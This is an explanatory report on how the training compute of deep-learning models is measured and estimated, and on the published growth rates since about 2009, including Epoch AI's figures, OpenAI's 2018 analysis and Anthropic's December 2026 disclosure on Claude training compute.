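# How fast the computing power used to train deep-learning systems has grown since 2009, and how stable that growth has been

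## What is training compute, and how is its growth expressed?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since about 2009, when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics chips, the training compute of the largest models has grown several-fold each year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5x per year for the largest language models since 2020.

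A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Deep learning means building networks with many layers and having a computer use examples to find good values for the parameters. This takes a lot of arithmetic, and the amount grows with the size of the network and the number of examples it learns from.

Forecasters care about how fast training compute grows because it helps them predict AI progress. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI, argued that more compute has tended to produce better models and that compute is much easier to measure than the other inputs to AI progress, algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", so most forecasts of AI include a forecast of compute.

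### What happens in a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train one model. It starts from more or less random parameters and proceeds in steps. In each step, the computer first does a forward pass, in which it passes a batch of examples through the network and every layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the products. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the output is a prediction of the next word or word fragment. The computer then compares the prediction with the right answer and, in the backward pass, works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Finally, it shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

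The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations of roughly equal size, one for its own parameters and one for the error signal that goes back to the previous layer (Epoch AI, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*).

Training the original Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models have followed since, took about 7 x 10^18 operations over 300,000 steps, with 25,000 word fragments in each step. That was small even then, and OpenAI listed it among results that had needed only modest compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 x 10^25 operations, almost three million times as many.

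Such totals leave out some of the computation used to develop a model. Developers often train a model several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, and their papers seldom report the operations used in these trials. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts only each model's final training run. Its dataset later grew into Epoch AI's public database, which is the basis for many published growth rates.

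### Operations and speed

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Floating-point is the usual way for a computer to store numbers that need not be whole, using digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Neural networks mostly multiply and then add, and many chips do both in a single instruction. Some measuring software counts that instruction as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers these conventions, counts it as two, to match the way manufacturers usually state chip speeds. The database does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although modern chips process 16-bit numbers much faster. Some of the growth in the count therefore comes from a shift to less precise, faster operations.

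FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of computation. It relates to FLOP, the total number of operations, as a car's speed relates to the distance it covers. If a cluster, meaning a set of chips linked by a fast network, reaches a given total in one month, it would take two months at half the speed.

The terms for compute are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 2018 analysis used "FLOPs" for the count of operations and "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out in a footnote that "compute" can also mean calculating speed or the chips themselves. OpenAI also popularised the petaflop/s-day, which is a count of operations despite the "/s" in its name. It equals 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 x 10^19 FLOP.

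Total and speed meet in one identity:

*training compute = number of chips x peak FLOP/s per chip x utilisation x duration*

A chip's peak speed is the theoretical maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real training runs fall well short of it, mainly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training operations, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Training throughput, the useful FLOP/s of the whole cluster, is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and by utilisation. Total compute is throughput multiplied by the duration of the run.

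OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. The V100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak of 125 x 10^12 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the total is 2,500 x 125 x 10^12 x 0.3 x 86,400 (the number of seconds in a day), or about 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP. The number of chip-days is enough to calculate the total compute but not the throughput. OpenAI could have used 250 chips for ten days or 25 chips for 100 days, and the larger cluster would have been ten times as fast.

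Distributed training means training one model on many chips at once. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the network, and the chips exchange results so that they all contribute to a single set of parameters.

A longer training run uses more compute even if the cluster is no faster. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest training runs has grown by about 1.5x per year since 2018, so the growth rate of training compute is a poor measure of growth in cluster speed.

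### Doubling times and annual growth factors

Authors state the same growth in different ways. Some give a doubling time, others an annual growth factor, so that "5x per year" means five times as much at the end of a year as at the start. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it doubles 12/*d* times in a year, and the annual growth factor is

*g = 2^(12/d)*

The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual growth factor *g*. Growth can also be expressed in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI's dashboard lets the reader switch between all three forms, and shows its headline rate as 5x per year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

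| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5x | 1.06 | about 42 billion-fold |
| 5.2 months | about 5x | 0.69 | about 9 million-fold |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | about 1 million-fold |
| 9 months | about 2.5x | 0.40 | about 10,000-fold |
| 24 months | about 1.4x | 0.15 | 32-fold |

The 3.4-month doubling time is OpenAI's figure from 2018. Nine months is how long the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been taking to double, by Epoch AI's count. Twenty-four months is roughly the doubling time in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

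Small differences in growth rate become very large over a decade. Compared with a doubling time of 6 months, one of 5.2 months gives more than eight times as much compute after ten years, and one of 3.4 months gives about 40,000 times as much. Annual growth factors also diverge. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as "4-5x/year", which is a narrow range for next year's largest model, but over ten years its two ends differ by a factor of nine.

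### Which models count

Most AI models are small, so a growth rate depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, and analysts mostly use one of two subsets.

Epoch AI classes a model as notable, whatever its size, if it meets at least one of the criteria on its *Inclusion* page: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance to date on a recognised task, historical significance, or a high training cost. A training cost counts as high if it exceeds $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can also add models they judge equally notable. In 2022 and 2024, a paper needed only 1,000 citations.

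Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. A model keeps the label after larger ones overtake it, but new models need more and more compute to qualify. Some analyses use a different cut-off, and the current dashboard follows the top five language models. The cut-off seems to have little effect on the measured growth rate. When Epoch AI tried every cut-off from five to twenty models, its estimates of growth between 2010 and May 2024 all fell between 5.15x and 5.44x per year.

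### Fitting a line to scattered points

No single model shows a growth rate, and the models of any one year differ enormously. Analysts therefore plot each model by its release date and its training compute, using a logarithmic scale on which every equal step upwards is a multiplication by ten. On an ordinary scale the latest few models would squash all the earlier ones flat against the bottom of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor becomes a straight line:

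*log10(compute) = a + b x years*

The slope *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, and 10^*b* is the annual growth factor. A slope of 0.6 means 4x per year and a slope of 0.7 means 5x. The constant *a* sets the height of the line. If one group of models uses a hundred times as much compute as another throughout, its line is two orders of magnitude higher but has the same slope. An error that affects all estimates by the same factor, such as a utilisation assumption that is too generous for every model, also moves the line up or down without changing its slope, whereas an error that grows or shrinks over the years changes the slope.

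An ordinary fit gives a modest academic model the same weight as the year's largest training run. A line fitted to notable models therefore tracks the typical notable model and can miss a change among the largest ones. Models also scatter considerably around the line. In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, the line accounted for about 70% of the variation in the logarithm of compute across the 98 models from 2010 to early 2022.

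Published growth rates usually come with a confidence interval, which analysts mostly obtain by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of models from the dataset, with repeats allowed, fit the line again, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 90% or 95% of the results form the interval. In each round, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because different ways of estimating the same model's compute had disagreed by about that much. They estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010–2022, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

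An interval of this kind reflects chance in which models were sampled and, where the analysts add such noise, random errors in the individual estimates. It narrows as the period gets longer. Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x per year among notable models from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the estimate was similar, at 4.4x, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over a little more than two years, growth is small relative to the variation among models, so claims that it has just sped up or stalled warrant caution.

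The interval assumes that the choice of models is right and that a straight line, or a line with one bend, is the right shape. These assumptions can matter more than the uncertainty the interval covers. For example, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x per year after a bend in the line around 2018, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. That estimate excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3x, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x. Each interval excludes the other central estimate, even though the two datasets differ by only two models.

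Bootstrapping also cannot correct for selection bias, because it only redraws models already in the dataset. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their data leaned towards academic publications, since companies disclose less about closed commercial systems. A confidence interval for past growth is also not a forecast, because it only shows how precisely the data determine the past growth rate, assuming there was a single rate.

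### Why the record starts around 2009

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. They do many simple calculations in parallel, which suits the multiplying and adding in a neural network. Researchers had trained some networks on GPUs by 2006, but 2009 is a convenient starting point because *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) showed that a GPU could train a network of 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks.

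The main published fits begin slightly after 2009. OpenAI's starts in 2012 with AlexNet, a GPU-trained network that won an image-recognition competition that September. Many accounts date the start of the deep-learning era to it. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010. They argued that training large models on GPUs was already common by then, that a few deep networks had achieved highly competitive results, and that speech-recognition researchers were starting to accept deep learning before AlexNet appeared. The choice of start year barely changes the estimated growth rate. In their data, training compute doubles every 5.6 months from 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2012.

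Training compute grew much more slowly before 2010. For 1952 to 2010, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about 21 months, close to Moore's law. That estimate rests on just 19 models, and coverage of the early decades is still thin. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. But even the shortest doubling time in the interval for the early period, 17 months, is nearly three times the longest in the interval for the years since 2010. The trend line becomes much steeper at the changeover but shows no sudden jump, so the exact date of the change remains a matter of judgement.

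## How is the compute of a single training run estimated?

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Otherwise, analysts have two standard methods. They can count the operations that the network and its data require, or they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, because the chip method usually needs a guess at utilisation.

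### Counting operations

Analysts estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the FLOP needed to process one training example by the number of examples and the number of times the run goes through them. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection in the network, one for multiplication and one for addition. The backward pass brings the total to about six per connection.

For a language model, the examples are tokens, the words or word fragments into which software splits the text. The number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, which gives a widely used rule of thumb:

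*training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens*

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 x 405 x 10^9 x 15.6 x 10^12, or about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP. This matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

The rule gives too low a figure for convolutional networks, which use each parameter many times per image because they slide the same small filter across the picture. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, so analysts count only the parameters active for that token.

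For a small model like the original Transformer, the rule of thumb can be more than a third too high. Epoch AI added up the model's operations layer by layer and got 3.1 x 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass, and about 7.0 x 10^18 FLOP for the full training run of 7.5 billion tokens. The rule, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 x 10^18. Most of the excess comes from counting 62 million parameters in tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The computer looks these lists up without doing any arithmetic. Without those tables, the rule gives 6.8 x 10^18.

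### Multiplying chips by time

The chip method uses the identity from the previous section. Papers often leave out one or more of its four terms, which the analyst then has to estimate. If a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI may infer it from the developer (Google tends to use its own chips, TPUs) or use the average speed of the chips in that year's papers.

The estimate also depends on the number format, because a chip has a different peak speed for each one. Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for most work before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for later large models from companies, whose engineers have good reason to use the faster format. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, reported a week of training on one V100 chip but didn't give the number format, and Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the result by a factor of four. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 chip can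 also mislead, because it includes speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that many of the network's parameters are zero, and these speeds are relevant only to running a finished model.

### AlexNet, worked both ways

AlexNet's creators published enough for OpenAI to use both methods. They had 1.2 million training images, went through them 90 times, and needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image for the forward pass. Each multiply-add is two operations, and the backward pass triples the total:

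*1.2 x 10^6 images x 90 passes x 0.75 x 10^9 multiply-adds x 2 x 3*

These rounded inputs multiply to 4.9 x 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's result is slightly lower, at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (4.7 x 10^17 FLOP), presumably because it used the unrounded inputs.

For the second calculation, OpenAI used a remark in the AlexNet paper that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 x 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI took the midpoint of 5.5 days and assumed a utilisation of 0.33:

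*2 chips x 1.58 x 10^12 FLOP/s x 0.33 x 5.5 days x 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5.0 x 10^17 FLOP*

OpenAI's estimate from the second method is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% more than the operation count. The two agree closely because OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at 33% of their peak, and the operation count implies about 31%. Had OpenAI assumed 50%, the second method would have given 7.5 x 10^17 FLOP, about 60% too high.

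OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems as well.

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) | Ratio of larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

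The methods agree well, but OpenAI did not assume the same utilisation for every system. Its policy was to replace the usual 33% where it had more specific information, and it assumed 50% for DeepSpeech2. At 33%, the chip method's estimate for DeepSpeech2 would have been only a little over half of the estimate from counting operations.

For models since 2012, OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two to three, and in most cases checked them with the researchers who had built the models. That margin is wider than the gaps in the table because some inputs were much less certain. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, OpenAI knew the hardware used to train a research version but not the production version, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. The production run therefore took 10 to 100 times as much compute as the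 research run. OpenAI multiplied the research figure by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and entered 79 petaflop/s-days, one of the higher points on its chart. The true figure could be three times higher or lower even if every other input is right.

For models from before 2012, OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute only to the right order of magnitude, because computer designs varied more then and many papers gave few details about the machines used.

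### When developers publish nothing

Both methods need facts that the leading companies now mostly keep secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI still estimates the compute of many of these companies' models, and grades each entry in its database by how far off the estimate might be. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives examples of the evidence behind each grade.

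| Grade | 90% interval | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | a technical paper says that 30,000 H100 chips ran for 45 days |
| Likely | within 10x either way | a detailed leak, or an engineer's remark on a podcast |
| Speculative | within 31x either way | the compute of other models with similar capabilities |

A model's grade depends on whichever is least certain of its parameter count, dataset size and compute, so the compute figure can be more certain than the grade suggests. Still, the intervals are wide. The top of a Speculative interval is almost a thousand times the bottom, about as much as training compute grows in five years at 4x per year.

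Training compute can be estimated from the cost of the run. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the chip method converts to FLOP. Anthropic indicated that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At an assumed $2 per hour, $40 million buys 20 million hours on H100s. With a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that is 2.9 x 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the model is 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 x 10^25 to 1.0 x 10^26 because neither the cost nor the price is exact.

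The size of a company's computing cluster can also help estimate training compute. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 3.0 x 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by Musk and xAI. It considered this estimate fairly precise. But a company's stock of chips gives only an upper limit on the compute it could have used for a training run, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

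Where there are no such clues, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated them from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst misses was DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 x 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 x 10^24.

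The benchmark method assumes that a model with undisclosed compute turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. DeepSeek-V2 was probably more efficient than those models. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

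When even this fails, an estimate can still be made by comparison with other models, as with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP, which it labels Speculative. It started from an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training probably used 1 to 4 x 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4 almost certainly used more, and Epoch AI thought 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 probable. It added that Opus 4 might be on the scale of "next-generation" models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. That barely narrows the range, because Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 x 10^25 and Grok-3 at 4.6 x 10^26, seven times as much.

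### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders got a rare chance to check such guesses on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. He wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year" used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) the same day. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's article contains the same statement and attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms.

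Anthropic's release also includes the words "in many cases they used considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes post-training (everything after pretraining), and reinforcement learning in particular. This makes the claim much stronger, because a limit on pretraining alone would have left room for a large and growing amount of reinforcement learning.

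Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed guesses about the size of leading models, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more compute, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov expects Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, to have used less.

Nesov had earlier guessed 3 x 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, at least three times the limit that McCandlish gave for most of the year's models. A discussion on the same forum, *my picture of the present in ai*, includes an argument that Mythos was plausibly big enough to make use of even more compute, 10^27 FLOP. If the best ratio is about 120 training tokens per active parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters needs 144 trillion tokens, and training it takes 6 x 1.2 x 10^12 x 144 x 10^12, or about 10^27, FLOP. The disclosure shows that a model can reach the frontier with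 a tenth of that compute, though it does not refute the estimate for Mythos, which may be an exception.

It also does not directly contradict Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, a model from the year before. But if most later Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, 1.5 x 10^26 is probably too high for Opus 4, and the lower part of Epoch AI's range looks more likely.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, and the disclosure supports its case. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

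### 16-bit and 8-bit operations

Part of the gap between Nesov's guess and Anthropic's figure may come from number precision. Developers long trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but recent chips can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process. Nesov estimates that the switch usually makes processing 2x faster, and 4.4x faster on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Compute estimates usually count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so switching can at least double a cluster's measured compute over the same training time.

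Nesov's 3 x 10^26 was a count of 8-bit operations, equivalent to the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and only about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. Half as many chips running at half the speed would perform a quarter of the operations, or about 7.5 x 10^25, which is under the limit. By this revised estimate, Nesov's original guess was too high by a factor of two in chips. The operation counts differ by a factor of four because they also reflect the change in number format.

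Getting the precision wrong affects only the chip method, because the rule of thumb depends only on the number of parameters and tokens.

### The compute that estimates leave out

Estimates normally cover only the final training run, so they omit failed runs and the trials mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) also excludes ensembles, in which developers train several copies of a model and combine their answers, according to a footnote.

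The boundary of a single training run is sometimes a matter of choice. Neural Architecture Search, the largest system in the table above, trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all of them because the search was the result the paper reported. If a team had tried 12,800 designs by hand and published the best, the same convention would have counted only the training of the published network.

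Sources differ in how they count fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Epoch AI's documentation puts it in a separate column, whereas the description that accompanies the data at Our World in Data defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. This made little difference when fine-tuning used little compute, but reinforcement learning can now take a substantial share of a run. It is also unclear what to count when a model continues the pretraining of an earlier one, as Nesov suspects some models from both OpenAI and Anthropic now do. Epoch AI includes the earlier model's compute, so a company that counts only the added training will report a lower figure for the same model.

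The omitted compute may be very large. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. On the assumptions used above for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so $10 billion would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money goes on serving customers, but even so, the final run of a typical Claude model can be only a small part of what Anthropic spends on compute.

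### What estimation errors do to a trend

How much errors this large distort a fitted growth rate depends on how they are distributed over time. Suppose one frontier model appears each year and true training compute grows by exactly 4x per year. The table compares a line fitted to the true values with lines fitted to two sets of faulty estimates, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Year | True compute | Scattered errors | Newest two 3x too high |
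|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2025 | 64 | 21 | 192 |
| 2026 | 256 | 768 | 768 |
| **Fitted growth per year** | **4x** | **4x** | **5.6x** |

With scattered errors, four of the five estimates are wrong by a factor of three, but the errors cancel and the fitted growth rate is correct. Real random errors rarely cancel exactly, so they make the fitted rate less certain. If the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two, 90% of fitted rates will fall between 2.8x and 5.7x per year with one model a year, and between 3.3x and 4.8x with four.

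If analysts overestimate the compute of every model from 2025 and 2026 by the same factor, adding more models does not correct the fitted growth rate. The rate in the last column is 5.6x a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 months instead of the true 6. With forty models a year, the rate would still be 5.6x, and the confidence interval would narrow around that wrong value.

In a longer series starting in 2012, with one model a year, the same two errors would raise the fitted rate only from 4x to 4.2x. Mistakes about the latest models therefore have fairly little effect on growth rates for the whole period since about 2010, but they can badly distort rates for the last few years.

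Compute estimates for recent models could be too high or too low. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for new models, because better algorithms let them reach a given score with less compute than the older models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason. Estimates that leave out reinforcement learning are too low, and the error is larger for recent language models because older ones used little of it.

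Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates were too high for at least one major developer, which would make a recent trend line too steep. The size of the correction is hard to predict because an overestimate can also affect which models count as frontier models. A Claude model that turns out to have used 5 x 10^25 FLOP might drop out of the top ten, and its data point would then be removed from the trend rather than lowered.

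## What growth rates have been published, and why do they differ?

Most published estimates put the doubling time of training compute between five and six months, or growth of about 4x to 5x per year. The main exception is the earliest estimate, from OpenAI, which was 3.4 months, or 11.5x per year. Most of the gap comes from the years each study covers and the models it includes. Differences in how the studies estimate a single model's compute explain little of it, because the later studies adopted OpenAI's methods.

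### The main estimates

For OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez selected fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published in enough detail to estimate it. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the analysis. OpenAI found that compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings in five years, between AlexNet in September 2012 and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017. OpenAI gives the doubling time as 3.4 months, without a confidence interval. An early commentary, *On AI and Compute*, quotes it as 3.5 months.

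Because of the second condition, OpenAI left out of the trend six recent papers that it listed as having needed only modest compute. One of them introduced the Transformer. AlphaGo Zero, published four months later, took nearly 20,000 times as much compute as the Transformer. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes the growth of unusually large training runs, not of important AI research in general.

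In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues compiled a broader sample of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet one of several notability criteria. These criteria were much like Epoch AI's current ones, but without the rule about training cost. Citations take years to accumulate, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards. They dropped five systems with unusually low compute for their time but kept those with unusually high compute.

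For the 98 systems since 2010, they found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months, which they rounded to six in their summary. It doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. For game-playing systems, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include no growth.

Sevilla and colleagues also thought that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, when companies began to train a few systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. The training compute of the 16 models in this group doubled only every 9.9 months. They warned that this slower growth might be noise because there were so few models.

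Two years later, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. Besides the 4.1x per year for notable models given earlier, they found growth of 5.3x per year for frontier models between 2010 and May 2024, and 9.5x per year for notable language models since June 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

Sevilla and Roldán did not think the training compute of language models could keep growing 9.5x per year. These models had started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. After mid-2020, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew about 5.0x per year, much like the frontier as a whole. The largest models of individual companies gave similar rates, with wide intervals: 5x per year for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 7x for Meta. The recommended summary of 4x to 5x per year is based on all these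 fits.

The 2022 and 2024 studies define the largest models differently, which helps explain why the 2022 study found much slower growth among them, with a doubling time of 9.9 months, or 2.3x per year. Its group begins in late 2015 and has some exceptionally large Go-playing systems near the start, which make the trend less steep. The 2024 study's top-ten rule can be applied from 2010, so its trend includes the rapid early growth from experiments on one or two graphics cards. Epoch AI prefers this rule partly because outliers affect it less.

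Epoch AI's current headline figure for notable models is that training compute has grown by 4.4x per year since 2010, which it also describes as doubling "roughly every six months". The regression results it publishes under the same headline give 4.7x per year, based on 428 models up to September 2025. Epoch AI does not explain the difference.

Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x per year.

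| Study | Models and period | Doubling time in months | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 large, well-known systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) | 4.4x (3.8x–5.3x) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3x (1.6x–2.9x) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 (5.5–6.4) | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) |
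| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at release, 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) | 5.3x (4.9x–5.7x) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable language models, June 2017–May 2024 | 3.7 (3.3–4.2) | 9.5x (7.4x–12.2x) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest language models, mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.2 (4.2–7.4) | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) |
| Epoch AI, current headline | notable models since 2010 | 5.6 | 4.4x |
| Epoch AI, current regression | 428 notable models, 2010–September 2025 | 5.4 (5.0–5.7) | 4.7x (4.3x–5.2x) |
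| Epoch AI, current | five largest language models since 2020 | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) | 5x (4x–6x) |

The intervals are 95% for the 2022 study and 90% for Epoch AI's figures.

### From 3.4 months to 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain in an appendix why their result differed so much from OpenAI's. When they started both analyses at AlexNet, their own doubling time was 5.7 months. It fell to 3.7 months after they also cut their data off in December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero. Their shortened dataset contained 31 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15.

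A sample twice as large gives nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI's when it covers the same years. The 95% interval for those years is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7. Even if the doubling time had held steady at 5.7 months, a five-year stretch could have looked as fast as the one OpenAI measured.

The authors then fitted the later years separately, and repeated each fit without the very large models.

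| Period | All systems | Without the very large ones |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| December 2017–February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |

The fitted trend is steeper in each half than over the whole period because the second half's line starts well below the end of the first. The first line reaches about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 x 10^19, a twentieth of that. A single line through all the data has to pass below the end of the first line and above the start of the second, so it is flatter than both. If the second line had started where the first one ended, the overall doubling time would have been about 4.0 months.

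Sevilla and colleagues suggested that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for ordinary systems and a higher one for very large systems. They preferred the second interpretation, partly because the largest projects seemed to have had exceptional budgets. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, at $12 million, compared with about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

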